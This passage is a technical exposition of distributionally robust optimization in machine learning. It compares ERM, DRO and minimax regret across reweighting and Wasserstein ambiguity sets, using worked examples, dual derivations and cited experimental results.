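DRO has lower risk than ERM whenever q is above 0.2, the midpoint between their predictions, whether or not q is in the set. At q = 0.15, which is in the set, DRO's guarantee holds, but its risk is 0.15, compared with 0.13 for ERM. DRO's risk is well below ERM's at q = 0.5, even though q is then outside the set and the guarantee fails. A trainer who knew that q would be 0.15 could use importance weighting and reach a risk of 0.1275.

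Neither ERM nor DRO can have lower risk than the other under every distribution in a set that contains the training distribution P. With a large sample, ERM has the lowest risk under P. Under the distribution in the set that is worst for ERM, ERM's risk is at least as high as DRO's worst-case risk, and therefore at least as high as DRO's risk under that same distribution.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, likewise write that DRO is not guaranteed to have a lower expected loss on new data than the ordinary solution, and that any improvement is likely to be small. They recommend treating DRO as a trade-off between expected loss and sensitivity, which they define as the rate at which the worst-case loss rises when the set begins to grow from a single distribution. In the two-group example, this rate is 1 − 2t per unit of B's share.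 DRO halves it from 0.8 to 0.4, but raises the risk from 0.09 to 0.13 if the shares don't change.

DRO's gain in the worst case can be small compared with what it loses under other distributions in the set. Fiechtner and Blanchet considered newspapers that cost 0.1 and sell for 2, with normally distributed demand of mean 100 and standard deviation 10. They used a sample of 1,000 and an ambiguity set of Wasserstein radius 10. ERM ordered 116.60 papers and DRO ordered 111.54. The smaller order raised the worst expected profit in the set from 167.36 to 167.57. But ERM earned more under most of the normal distributions in the set, and its advantage there was larger than DRO's advantage under the others.

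What membership implies about excess test risk is also weak. Subtracting the lowest risk under Q from both sides of the guarantee gives

excess of DRO under Q ≤ V(f_DRO) − min over f of R_Q(f)

The right-hand side is small only if Q is nearly as hard to predict as the worst case. At q = 0.05 it is 0.21 − 0.0475 = 0.1625, while the actual excess is 0.0625. ERM's excess is at most 0.04 in this set, so ERM has the better worst case by this measure, even though it ignores the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds DRO's excess risk for one given Q, and the bound includes a penalty for the radius even when the set contains Q.

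### Minimising the largest excess test risk

A learner that wants low excess risk throughout the set can optimise for it directly. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose solving

min over f in F of max over Q in U of [ R_Q(f) − min over g in F of R_Q(g) ]

Regret is another name for excess risk, so this is the minimax regret criterion. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) cites an earlier version for classifiers, in a 2007 paper by Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro on minimax regret when the class shares are imprecise.

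In the two-group example the excess is (t − q)², so the midpoint of the range, t = 0.175, minimizes the largest excess. Its largest excess is 0.125², or about 0.016, compared with 0.0625 for DRO and 0.04 for ERM. At q = 0.15 its risk is 0.128, almost as low as with the true ratio. But its worst-case risk is 0.226, higher than DRO's 0.21.

The two criteria differ because some test distributions are noisier than others, in the sense that even the best model in the class has a higher risk under them. In the example this lowest risk is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 at one end of the range and 0.21 at the other. When the loss and the set are convex, and under mild further conditions, the minimum and maximum in the DRO problem can change places:

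min over f of max over Q of R_Q(f) = max over Q of min over f of R_Q(f)

DRO therefore trains for the distribution on which the best achievable risk is highest. In the example, that is q = 0.3, and DRO makes the same prediction as importance weighting for that share. Agarwal and Zhang show that the minimax regret model also solves a weighted problem, for some mixture of the distributions in the set. In the example, the mixture weights q = 0.05 and q = 0.3 equally, so B's average share is 0.175.

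If the lowest risk is the same for every distribution in the set, subtracting it does not change the ranking of the models, so the two criteria agree. This happens when the model is given the group and can predict every outcome perfectly.

Agarwal and Zhang constructed an example in which unequal noise has a larger effect. Under one distribution the outcome is always 0.1, and under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

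| Prediction | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, coin toss | Highest risk | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 on a coin toss that nobody can predict well and raises it by 0.21 on an outcome that is easy to predict. Minimax regret picks 0.3.

Regret can also be easier to estimate than risk. Much of the noise cancels when two models' losses on the same example are subtracted, so the difference varies less than either loss. For squared loss and a convex model class, Agarwal and Zhang proved that if some model has almost no excess under any distribution in the set, sampling adds an error of order B/n to the largest excess. B is an upper bound on the density ratios, and the rate leaves out the dependence on the richness of the model class and the number of distributions. They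 also found a problem in which the worst-case risk of the model that DRO learns from a sample approaches its optimum no faster than 1/√n.

### The case for each criterion

DRO is the natural choice when the loss itself has consequences, for instance when a buyer will reject any system with a risk above 0.22. In the two-group example, DRO guarantees a risk below 0.22. The minimax regret prediction guarantees only that no other model would have done much better, so its risk could exceed the buyer's limit.

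Minimax regret can also lead to choices that are hard to defend. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two test distributions, where η is very small.

| Model | Risk under Q₁ | Risk under Q₂ | Highest risk | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + η | 0.4 | 0.5 + η | 0.5 + η |

Minimax regret picks f₂ and DRO picks f₃. Agarwal and Zhang call DRO's choice arguably the right one, since f₃ is much better under Q₂ and almost as good under Q₁. Minimax regret picks f₂ only because the class contains f₁, which neither criterion selects. Without f₁, the lowest risk under Q₁ would be 0.5, the largest excess of f₃ would fall to η, and minimax regret would also pick f₃. Adding a model to the class can therefore reverse how minimax regret ranks two others, which cannot happen under DRO.

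The argument for minimax regret is strongest when the set contains both easy and hard distributions and the trainer has no control over the difficulty. A worst-case bound is then loose for the easy distributions. The minimax regret prediction of 0.175 has risk at most 0.016 above the lowest risk under Q, for every Q in the set. At q = 0.05 this bounds the risk at about 0.063, while DRO's guarantee is still 0.21.

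Later work has narrowed the conditions under which minimax regret improves on ERM. Fiechtner and Blanchet proved that ERM already minimises the largest regret if the loss is a convex quadratic function of the decision and the data together, neither is constrained, and the set is a Wasserstein ball of order 2 or more around the training data. In the simplest case, predicting a number under squared error, the ball allows the mean to move equally far in both directions, so the training mean, which ERM predicts, is the midpoint of the possible means. In the two-group example, ERM predicts 0.1, which is below the midpoint of the range 0.05 to 0.3. If the range were 0 to 0.2, minimax regret would also pick 0.1, and DRO would pick 0.2.

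For other smooth losses with a single best ERM solution, Fiechtner and Blanchet showed that the regret-optimal decision moves away from ERM more slowly than in proportion to the radius, while DRO's decision typically moves in proportion. The criteria differ more when the loss has kinks or the set is large. In the newsvendor problem, minimax regret orders 125.48 papers, more than ERM, while DRO orders fewer. Unsold papers are cheap and missed sales are expensive, so the larger order has a largest regret of only 3.07, compared with 6.04 for ERM and 8.79 for DRO. However, when the loss is the maximum of several linear functions, even evaluating the largest regret of one decision is NP-hard in general, while the corresponding DRO problem is tractable.

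Linear regression falls outside the result on quadratic losses, because its loss involves the product of a coefficient and an input. Nietert and Kuhn studied this case for test distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training distribution. With one input and one output, the lowest achievable value of the largest regret is close to

κε², where κ = 1 + a² + σ²/s

for small ε. Here a is the regression slope, σ² is the mean squared error of the best linear prediction, and s is the mean squared input. As ε goes to zero, ERM, DRO and minimax regret all come within a constant factor of the best rate. At a fixed ε, ERM's regret can be arbitrarily large even when κ is small. DRO still matches the best rate when there is one output, but with m noisy outputs and at least as many inputs its regret can be larger by a factor of order √m. Independent noise in the outputs adds the same amount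 to every model's risk and so cancels from the regret, but it still affects which model DRO selects.

Nietert and Kuhn confirmed the difference in simulations with 10 to 200 inputs and as many outputs. The regret of DRO grew roughly as the square root of the dimension, while the regret of the minimax-regret method did not grow. A simpler method did equally well in theory, and its regret did not grow in the simulations either. It adds to the ordinary squared error a penalty of ε² times the square of the largest factor by which the coefficient matrix can stretch an input. For linear regression, a learner can therefore get the best rate for the largest regret without solving a minimax problem.

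## Sets of reweighted training distributions

A trainer who knows the relevant groups can state a range for each group's share of the test population. When the relevant groups are unknown, as is often the case, the trainer can instead limit how far the density ratio w can differ from 1 overall, without saying which examples will become more common.

An f-divergence summarises the density ratio in one number:

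D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(w)]

The f-divergence D(Q‖P) is the average of φ(w) under P, where w is the ratio of Q's density to P's and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The function φ is usually written f, which gives the divergence its name. If Q equals P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Choosing φ(w) = w log w gives the KL divergence, and φ(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. The f-divergence ball of radius r contains every distribution Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r. A related set caps the ratio at c, so no example can become more than c times as common as it is under P.

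By the weighting identity, the risk under Q is E_P[wℓ], where ℓ is the model's loss on an example. Finding the worst distribution in the ball therefore means choosing weights:

maximise E_P[wℓ] subject to w ≥ 0, E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[φ(w)] ≤ r

An imaginary adversary assigns the n training examples weights that average 1, with the most weight on the examples the model gets most wrong. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes distributionally robust optimization (DRO) over a ball of these reweighted distributions as importance weighting without a known test distribution.

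In the two-group example, a test share of 0.3 for group B gives density ratios of 3 and 7/9, so the smallest cap that allows it is 3. The smallest chi-square radius that allows it is 0.1 × (3 − 1)² + 0.9 × (7/9 − 1)² = 0.444, and the smallest KL radius is 0.3 log 3 + 0.7 log(7/9) = 0.154. With these values, each of the three sets allows any share from 0 to 0.3. Everyone in a group has the same loss, so the adversary can affect the risk only through B's share. DRO therefore gives t = 0.3 and a worst-case risk of 0.21 for all three sets, as it did for the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.3.

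The sets differ in how they treat rarer groups. The table gives the largest share of the test distribution that a group can have in each set.

| Share in training | Cap of 3 | Chi-square radius 0.444 | KL radius 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

KL divergence permits the largest weights on rare examples because its penalty on a weight w, w log w, grows more slowly than the chi-square penalty, (w − 1)². The chi-square divergence equals the mean squared weight minus 1, so its radius limits the mean squared weight, which determines how noisy importance weighting is.

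### From many weights to one number

Maximising over a separate weight for every example looks expensive, but an equivalent problem, the dual, has only one or two unknowns. The derivation is short for chi-square. The radius limits the mean squared weight to 1 + r. Take any number η. Because the weights average 1,

E_P[wℓ] = η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)]

Write (ℓ − η)₊ for ℓ − η where it is positive and 0 elsewhere. No weight is negative, so this replacement cannot lower the right-hand side:

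E_P[wℓ] ≤ η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)₊]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the root mean squares of its factors, which gives

E_P[wℓ] ≤ η + √(1 + r) · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²])

This holds for every η, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is also an upper bound. Both inequalities become equalities when w is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊, and at the best η these weights use up the radius exactly. (If the radius is so large that the adversary can put all the weight on the highest loss, the worst-case risk is simply that loss.) Therefore

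worst-case risk = min over η of { η + √(1 + r) · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]) }

At t = 0.3 in the two-group example, the losses are 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B. The best η is −0.05, so (ℓ − η)₊ is 0.14 for A and 0.54 for B. These values are proportional to the weights 7/9 and 3. The formula gives −0.05 + 0.26 = 0.21.

The other two sets have similar duals. For a cap, the limit w ≤ c replaces Cauchy–Schwarz in the derivation. For KL, the dual is the minimum over γ > 0 of γ log E_P[exp(ℓ/γ)] + γr.

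| Set | Worst-case weight on an example with loss ℓ | In the example at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | Proportional to exp(ℓ/γ) | γ = 0.296 |
| Chi-square ball | Proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ | η = −0.05 |
| Cap c | c if ℓ is above η, 0 if it is below | η = 0.09 |

Under a cap, examples whose loss is exactly η share the remaining weight. In all three sets the weight never falls as the loss rises. KL gives every example some weight, while the other two can give the easiest examples zero weight. When the chi-square weights are all positive, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the loss. In the example this is 0.13 + 0.667 × 0.12 = 0.21.

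Duchi and Namkoong work with a family of divergences in which φ grows like w to the power k. KL is the limit as k falls to 1, chi-square is k = 2, and the cap corresponds to infinite k. They define chi-square with a factor of one half, so the radius of 0.444 is 0.222 in their notation. For k above 1, their dual is

min over η of { η + (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k*)])^(1/k*) }, where k* = k/(k − 1)

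and ρ is the radius. A smaller k gives a larger set at the same radius, and a higher power of the loss enters the average. The loss must therefore have a finite moment of order k*. KL demands still more, since the average of exp(ℓ/γ) must be finite for some γ.

### The mean loss on the worst fraction

For a cap c, the dual is

min over η of { η + c · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] }

This is the conditional value at risk, which Rockafellar and Uryasev studied in 2000 as a way to limit losses on investment portfolios. It equals the mean loss on the worst fraction 1/c of the examples. With a cap of 3 and t = 0.3, the worst third is all of group B, which makes up 10% of the population, plus members of group A who make up another 23.3% of the population. Their mean loss is 3 × (0.1 × 0.49 + 0.233 × 0.09) = 0.21.

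Duchi and Namkoong note that, with a cap of c, the set contains exactly the distributions that could make up at least 1/c of P. A cap of 3 therefore covers every subpopulation that forms at least a third of the training distribution, whether or not anyone has identified it. To cover a test population made up entirely of group B, the cap must be 10. DRO then picks t = 0.5, as it does for every cap of 5 or more.

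Duchi and Namkoong proved a more general version of this for squared error and several hidden groups, each with its own mean and the same normal noise. With a cap of 1, the prediction is the overall mean. As the cap grows without limit, the prediction approaches the point that minimizes the largest distance to any group mean. The method doesn't need group labels or the number of groups.

In some problems, DRO over these sets has the same solution as minimising the average risk. If a linear model is well specified and the noise at each input is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise the probability that the absolute error exceeds any given threshold. They therefore minimise the worst-case risk for every f-divergence and every radius. Duchi and Namkoong warn that, with a finite sample, the robust estimate may be less precise than ordinary least squares.

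### Training with worst-case weights

The dual turns a minimum of a maximum into a single minimisation over the model's parameters and η. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so is the whole problem, and for small data sets Duchi and Namkoong give it to a standard convex solver. For data sets of about 1,000 to 100,000 examples, they use gradient descent and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the current model's loss on every training example.
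2. Find the worst-case weights for these losses.
3. Average the gradients of the individual losses using these weights, and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

The second step is a one-dimensional search. For chi-square, the learner can guess η, make the weights proportional to (ℓ − η)₊, scale them to average 1 and compute the divergence. The learner then raises η if the divergence is below the radius and lowers it if the divergence is above. Each guess halves the search interval, so a few dozen are enough. The third step gives the correct gradient of the worst-case risk if the worst-case weights are unique, which they are in this family unless all the losses are equal.

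In the two-group example, gradient descent starts from ERM's prediction of t = 0.1, where the losses are 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B and the weights are 7/9 and 3. The weighted gradient, 2(t − 0.3), is then −0.4. With a step size of 0.25, the prediction moves to 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.275, and approaches 0.3. The weights stay the same because B's loss is always higher than A's. With more than two loss values, the weights usually change at every step. They also depend on the losses of all the examples, so computing them from small batches introduces a bias.

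### How robustness can slow learning

Duchi and Namkoong measured the cost of robustness in training examples. They fix the radius as the sample grows, unlike work that shrinks it to guard only against sampling error. If losses lie between 0 and a fixed maximum and k is finite and above 1, the worst-case risk of the model trained on the sample exceeds the lowest in the class by at most a constant times

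n^(−1/max(k*, 2))

apart from a logarithmic factor and a term for the richness of the model class. They also proved lower bounds for a problem with one parameter and a linear loss. No method can improve on this rate there by more than logarithmic factors.

| Power k | Rate | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |

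Chi-square DRO therefore learns at the usual rate, and the slowdown begins when k is below 2. Rare examples with high losses cause it. Suppose one example in 1,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. About 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no example with a loss of 1, and every reweighting of such a sample gives a risk of zero. The true worst-case risk is 0.003 with a cap of 3, about 0.02 in the chi-square ball of radius 0.444 and about 0.05 in the KL ball of radius 0.154. The learner needs more examples when the set lets the adversary give rare events more weight.

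The finite-sample upper bounds do not cover KL or the cap. One of the lower bounds covers KL because it applies to any φ that grows no faster than w^k for some k > 1, and w log w grows more slowly than every such power. So in the worst case, the error under KL shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of n.

The bounds are more informative about how fast the error shrinks with more examples than about how large it is. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the error in the estimated worst-case risk is 4.4 at chi-square radius 0.444, although that risk cannot exceed 1.

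The slow rates are also worst cases over training distributions. Duchi and Namkoong proved that, for a single fixed P, the learned parameters approach their limit at the rate 1/√n and are approximately normally distributed, so a trainer can compute confidence intervals. Their proof requires that φ grow at least as fast as some power above 1, that the dual be smooth and have a unique solution, and that the losses have enough finite moments. In the two-group example, the prediction converges at this rate for all three sets, but with different constants. With 100 training examples, its standard deviation is about 0.05 for KL, 0.06 for chi-square and 0.09 for the cap, compared with 0.03 for ERM. KL has the smallest error of the three here, despite having the worst rate in theory, because group B is common enough to appear in almost every sample.

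### What no radius can cover

Like importance weighting, these sets cannot account for test points outside the support of P, however large the radius or cap. If the test population in the two-group example included a third group with outcome 2, the worst case over the largest ball would still be a mixture of A and B. The prediction would never exceed 0.5, and the guarantee would not apply.

Reweighting also cannot give an input a label that it never has in the training distribution. If every training image of a cat has the label "cat", no reweighting produces a cat with the label "dog". The adversary can, however, change how common each existing label is at a given input, which makes the set wider than one that allows only covariate shift.

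A ball around the training sample is narrower still, because it contains only reweightings of the n training examples. With 20 examples, the sample contains nobody from group B about 12% of the time, and DRO then predicts 0 whatever the radius. If the inputs are continuous, a realistic test distribution is never in the ball around the sample, because such a distribution gives each training point a probability of zero. The learner must then rely on Q being in the ball around P, and on results such as Duchi and Namkoong's to connect that ball to the one around the sample.

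### The objection from classification

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which is its risk under the 0-1 loss (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer). *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved that under this loss, DRO over an f-divergence ball selects the same classifiers as ordinary training.

Their first theorem compares two classifiers. If the first has a worst-case error below 100%, then it has a lower worst-case error than the second exactly when it has a lower error under P. The theorem requires no assumptions about the model class or the data, and it also holds with the training sample in place of P. The proof relies on the loss having only two values. The adversary gains nothing by giving different weights to two mistakes, so it can give one weight to all mistakes and another to all correct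 answers. The worst-case error then depends only on the number of mistakes and rises with it.

For chi-square, a classifier with error e has worst-case error

e + √(r · e(1 − e))

until this reaches 1. At radius 0.444, an error of 10% becomes 0.1 + 0.667 × 0.3 = 30%, and an error of 20% becomes 0.2 + 0.667 × 0.4 = 46.7%. A KL radius of 0.154 turns the same two errors into 30% and 44.6%, and a cap of 3 turns them into 30% and 60%. The ranking is the same each time. Only classifiers that are wrong on more than 69% of the training distribution tie, at 100%, in the chi-square ball.

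DRO's guarantee still holds for classification. A classifier with a 10% training error has an error of at most 30% anywhere in the ball. But the classifier with the lowest training error already has the best such guarantee, so DRO adds nothing to ERM. Using the worst-case error to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation also leads to the same choice as using the ordinary error.

In practice, learners minimise a surrogate such as the logistic loss instead of the 0-1 loss, because the 0-1 loss is not continuous. DRO can change which model has the lowest surrogate risk. The second theorem of Hu and colleagues covers this case under strong assumptions: the learner knows P exactly, the model class contains all measurable functions and φ is differentiable. The surrogate must also treat the classes symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it without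 restrictions also minimises the error rate. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses meet both conditions. Every DRO solution then makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for P, except possibly at inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives no probability. At least one solution agrees with that classifier at every input in the support of P.

The two-group example behaves this way if the prediction t is rounded to 0 or 1. A larger radius moves t from 0.1 towards 0.5 but never past it. The rounded prediction is 0 under ERM, and also under DRO whenever t is below 0.5.

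The third theorem does not assume an unlimited model class or knowledge of P. It applies to any differentiable loss and any model with a single numerical output, including a deep network. For every stationary point of DRO training (a point where the gradient is zero), there is a steeper loss for which the same point is a stationary point of ERM on the same data. A loss is steeper if its slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss rises. In this theorem, the factor is the adversary's weight. The exponential loss, for instance, is steeper than the logistic loss. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear, the stationary point is the global optimum of both problems. The steeper loss is again classification-calibrated if the original is convex and calibrated and the adversary gives some weight to examples on the decision boundary, as it always does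 for KL.

Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still targets the best classifier for the training distribution, and that the steeper loss makes it more sensitive to outliers. They draw a different conclusion from the same theorem for regression, where people usually judge a model by the same loss used to train it. Lowering the worst case of that loss is therefore a real gain, as in the two-group example under squared error.

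The third theorem allows DRO and ERM to produce different classifiers when the model class is limited, because two calibrated losses can lead to different classifiers if neither can reach the best one. Duchi and Namkoong found such a difference with linear classifiers on features from LeNet, an early image-recognition network. They used chi-square DRO and trained on handwritten digits, with up to 10% replaced by typed digits. When 10% of the training digits were typed, the error on typed digits was 2.1% for ERM and 0.61% for DRO with a large radius. DRO raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. When no training digits were typed, the error on typed digits was 17.35% for ERM and 16.78% for DRO. These results are consistent with the theorems, since the model class is restricted and the loss is a surrogate, but they show that how much the theorems matter in practice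 depends on how flexible the model is.

### Weights shared within categories

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They divide the training data into categories and require the adversary to give the same weight to every example in a category. The set then allows only subpopulation shifts among these categories. The trainer has to choose the categories based on knowledge of what may change. They could be class labels, disease subtypes, or the times and places of data collection.

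Suppose group B makes up 10% of the training data and group A the rest. One classifier is wrong on all of group B and right on all of group A, and another is wrong on 12% of each group, so their training errors are 10% and 12%. With a separate weight for each example and a chi-square radius of 0.444, their worst-case errors are 30% and 33.7%, so the first classifier is better on both measures. If all examples in a group must share one weight, the first classifier's worst-case error is still 30%, but the second's is 12%, because changing the groups' shares does not affect it. The second classifier then has the lower worst-case error despite its higher training error.

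For chi-square and a radius small enough to keep all the weights positive, the worst-case error over categories is

error under P + √r × (standard deviation of the error across categories)

The weights have the same form as before, with a category's mean loss in place of an example's loss. KL, for example, multiplies each category's weight by exp(mean loss/γ). Computing the weights takes little time because there are usually far fewer categories than examples. Hu and colleagues proved that for linear models, with further conditions on the loss and the regularisation, the learned parameters converge at a rate of n^(−1/4). They expect that the usual n^(−1/2) may be attainable for particular divergences.

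They tested the remedy on eight data sets with linear models, cross-entropy loss and a KL radius of 0.5. The categories were either the classes themselves or the finer classes they had merged to form them, such as the ten digits when the task was to tell odd from even. The table shows some results, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The worst-case columns give the highest error that changes in the category shares can cause within the same radius.

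| Data and categories | Error, ERM | Error, category DRO | Worst case, ERM | Worst case, plain DRO | Worst case, category DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), classes | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter (images of letters), classes | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage (satellite images), classes | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), merged classes | 13.3% | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 19.9% |
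| Letter, merged classes | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |

With classes as categories, category DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM on every data set except satimage, seven of the eight. With merged classes, it did so on all four data sets tested. Its error on the training distribution was often higher than ERM's, and nearly double in the last row. With a chi-square ball of the same radius, category DRO no longer helped on the merged letter data, where its worst-case error was 38.9%, compared with 38.0% for ERM.

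In the KL experiments with classes as categories, plain DRO, which has a weight for each example, had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight data sets. It reached the lowest worst-case cross-entropy, as its objective requires. On the small data set blood, its cross-entropy was 0.69 both on average and in the worst case, while ERM's was 0.52 on average and 1.04 in the worst case. A model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half for every input also has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.69. At this radius, plain DRO had apparently produced a model close to that one, which is the equivalent of predicting 0.5 in the two-group example.

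These experiments favour category DRO, because Hu and colleagues evaluated every method with the same categories, divergence and radius that category DRO used in training. Category DRO lowered the worst-case error it is designed to lower, but Hu and colleagues did not test it when the trainer chooses the wrong categories or the distribution changes within a category.

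## Sets defined by how far data points move

Reweighting changes how common training examples are but cannot add examples that P never produces. An ambiguity set can include distributions with new examples if it limits how far probability mass moves instead of how much its weight changes. Such a set suits shifts like colour drift in a camera, where almost every test image is new but close to some training image.

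### The Wasserstein ball

A transport plan describes how to turn P into Q by moving probability mass. Formally it is a joint distribution π of pairs (z, z′), where z has distribution P and z′ has distribution Q, and it records how much mass goes from each z to each z′. The type-p Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest plan when moving a unit of mass costs the distance raised to the power p:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over π of E_π[‖z − z′‖^p] )^(1/p)

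The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε.

In the two-group example the model has no inputs, so a data point is just an outcome. Raising group B's share from 0.1 to 0.3 means moving 20% of the mass from 0 to 1. The mass times the squared distance it moves is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2, so the type-2 distance is √0.2 ≈ 0.447. Suppose instead that 80% of the test population belongs to A, 10% to B and 10% to a third group with outcome 2. The optimal plan moves 10% of the mass from 0 to 1 and 10% from 1 to 2. The total is again 0.2, so this distribution is just as close to P, but no f-divergence ball of any radius contains it.

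Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) point out in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* that a Wasserstein ball around the training sample can also contain a continuous P, which a KL ball around the sample never does. With a large enough radius, the Wasserstein ball contains P at any chosen confidence level below 100%.

### A price for moving each point

The worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball has a dual with one unknown, a price λ per unit of transport cost. Take any Q in the ball and a plan π with an average cost of at most ε^p. Then for every λ ≥ 0,

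E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λε^p + E_π[ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖^p]

because the right-hand side adds λ times the unspent part of the budget, which is never negative. For each starting point z, the quantity in brackets is at most its highest value over all destinations:

ℓ_λ(z) = max over z′ of { ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖^p }

So λε^p + E_P[ℓ_λ(z)] is an upper bound on the risk under Q for every λ. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, present the theorem that the lowest of these bounds is exact under mild conditions on the loss:

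worst-case risk = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + E_P[ℓ_λ(z)] }

Each training point moves to the place where the increase in loss exceeds the transport penalty by the most, and it stays where it is if no move increases the loss by more than the penalty. If several destinations are equally good, the point's mass can be split between them.

The formula has only one λ, but it requires a separate search for every training point, and whether DRO is practical depends on how hard that search is. DRO can be easier than computing the Wasserstein distance, which is intractable in general, even between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on two points. One reason is that a worst-case distribution around n training examples, if one exists, needs at most n + 1 points.

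### A set that contains Q and leaves the predictor unchanged

Suppose the trainer in the two-group example uses a type-2 ball and lets outcomes be any real number. If λ is above 1, the best destination for an outcome y is

z′ = t + (y − t) · λ/(λ − 1)

which is on the same side of the prediction t but further away. The value ℓ_λ(y) is then (y − t)² · λ/(λ − 1). Writing R for the training risk of t,

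worst-case risk = min over λ > 1 of { λε² + R · λ/(λ − 1) } = (√R + ε)²

where the best price is λ = 1 + √R/ε.

This expression rises with R, so the prediction with the lowest training risk also has the lowest worst-case risk. DRO therefore keeps ERM's t = 0.1 at every radius. At radius 0.447, the smallest that includes the test distribution with share 0.3, the risk is guaranteed to be at most (0.3 + 0.447)² = 0.558, while the actual risk at that share is 0.25. In the worst case, members of A have outcome −0.15 and members of B have outcome 2.34. These outcomes are much more spread out than the real ones, but their mean is still 0.1, so no other prediction would have a lower risk.

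If the trainer knows that outcomes are always 0 or 1, every change of outcome costs 1, and a radius of 0.447 lets 20% of the mass change. The ball then contains every distribution whose share of 1s is between 0 and 0.3, so DRO gives t = 0.3 and guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.21. The result is the same if outcomes can be anything between 0 and 1. For t below 1/2, moving an outcome from 0 to z raises the loss by 1 − 2t/z per unit of cost, which is largest at z = 1.

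Q lies just inside the ball in both cases, but the other distributions in the ball differ. When outcomes are unrestricted, some of these are so much worse than Q that they alone determine the prediction. Checking that a set contains the likely test distributions is therefore not enough to show that DRO will help with them.

### Robustness as a norm penalty

For some models, DRO over a Wasserstein ball is the same as ERM with a familiar penalty. Take logistic regression with labels y = ±1, score w·x and loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Let the inputs move anywhere and the labels not at all, and use a type-1 ball. Moving x by a distance d changes the score by at most d‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the coefficients. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so the average loss rises by at most ε‖w‖\*. The adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes by moving a tiny fraction of the examples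 extremely far, to where the slope is almost 1. Hence

worst-case risk = average training loss + ε‖w‖\*

The radius is the weight on the penalty, and the distance measure determines the penalty's form. Suppose w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1.

| Distance between two inputs | Dual norm of w | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.5 |
| Largest change in any coordinate | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
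| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | largest of 3 and 4 = 4 | 0.4 |

Kuhn and colleagues give the same formula for the hinge loss of support vector machines. For linear regression with squared error and a type-2 ball in which only inputs move, the worst-case risk is (√R + ε‖w‖\*)². In the two-group example, the outcome moves instead of the inputs. Moving it a distance d away from the prediction adds d to the error for any t, so a constant 1 replaces the norm and the penalty does not affect the prediction.

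Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show more broadly that DRO over a type-1 ball has the same solutions as ERM at every radius if the loss is convex in the data, the data can lie anywhere and the steepest slope of the loss does not depend on the decision. The guarantee can still be tight in such cases. With absolute error in place of squared error, ERM and DRO both predict the median outcome, which is 0. The share 0.3 is at a type-1 distance of 0.2, and the worst-case risk at that radius is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which equals the risk at share 0.3. By contrast, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that in a portfolio problem where the slope depends on how much money goes into each asset, the robust portfolio approaches an equal split as the radius grows.

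### Where convexity and limited slopes matter

A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if it never changes by more than L per unit of distance. For any such loss, convex or not, the worst-case risk is at most the average training loss plus εL. The bound is exact for a type-1 ball if the loss is convex in the data and the data can lie anywhere.

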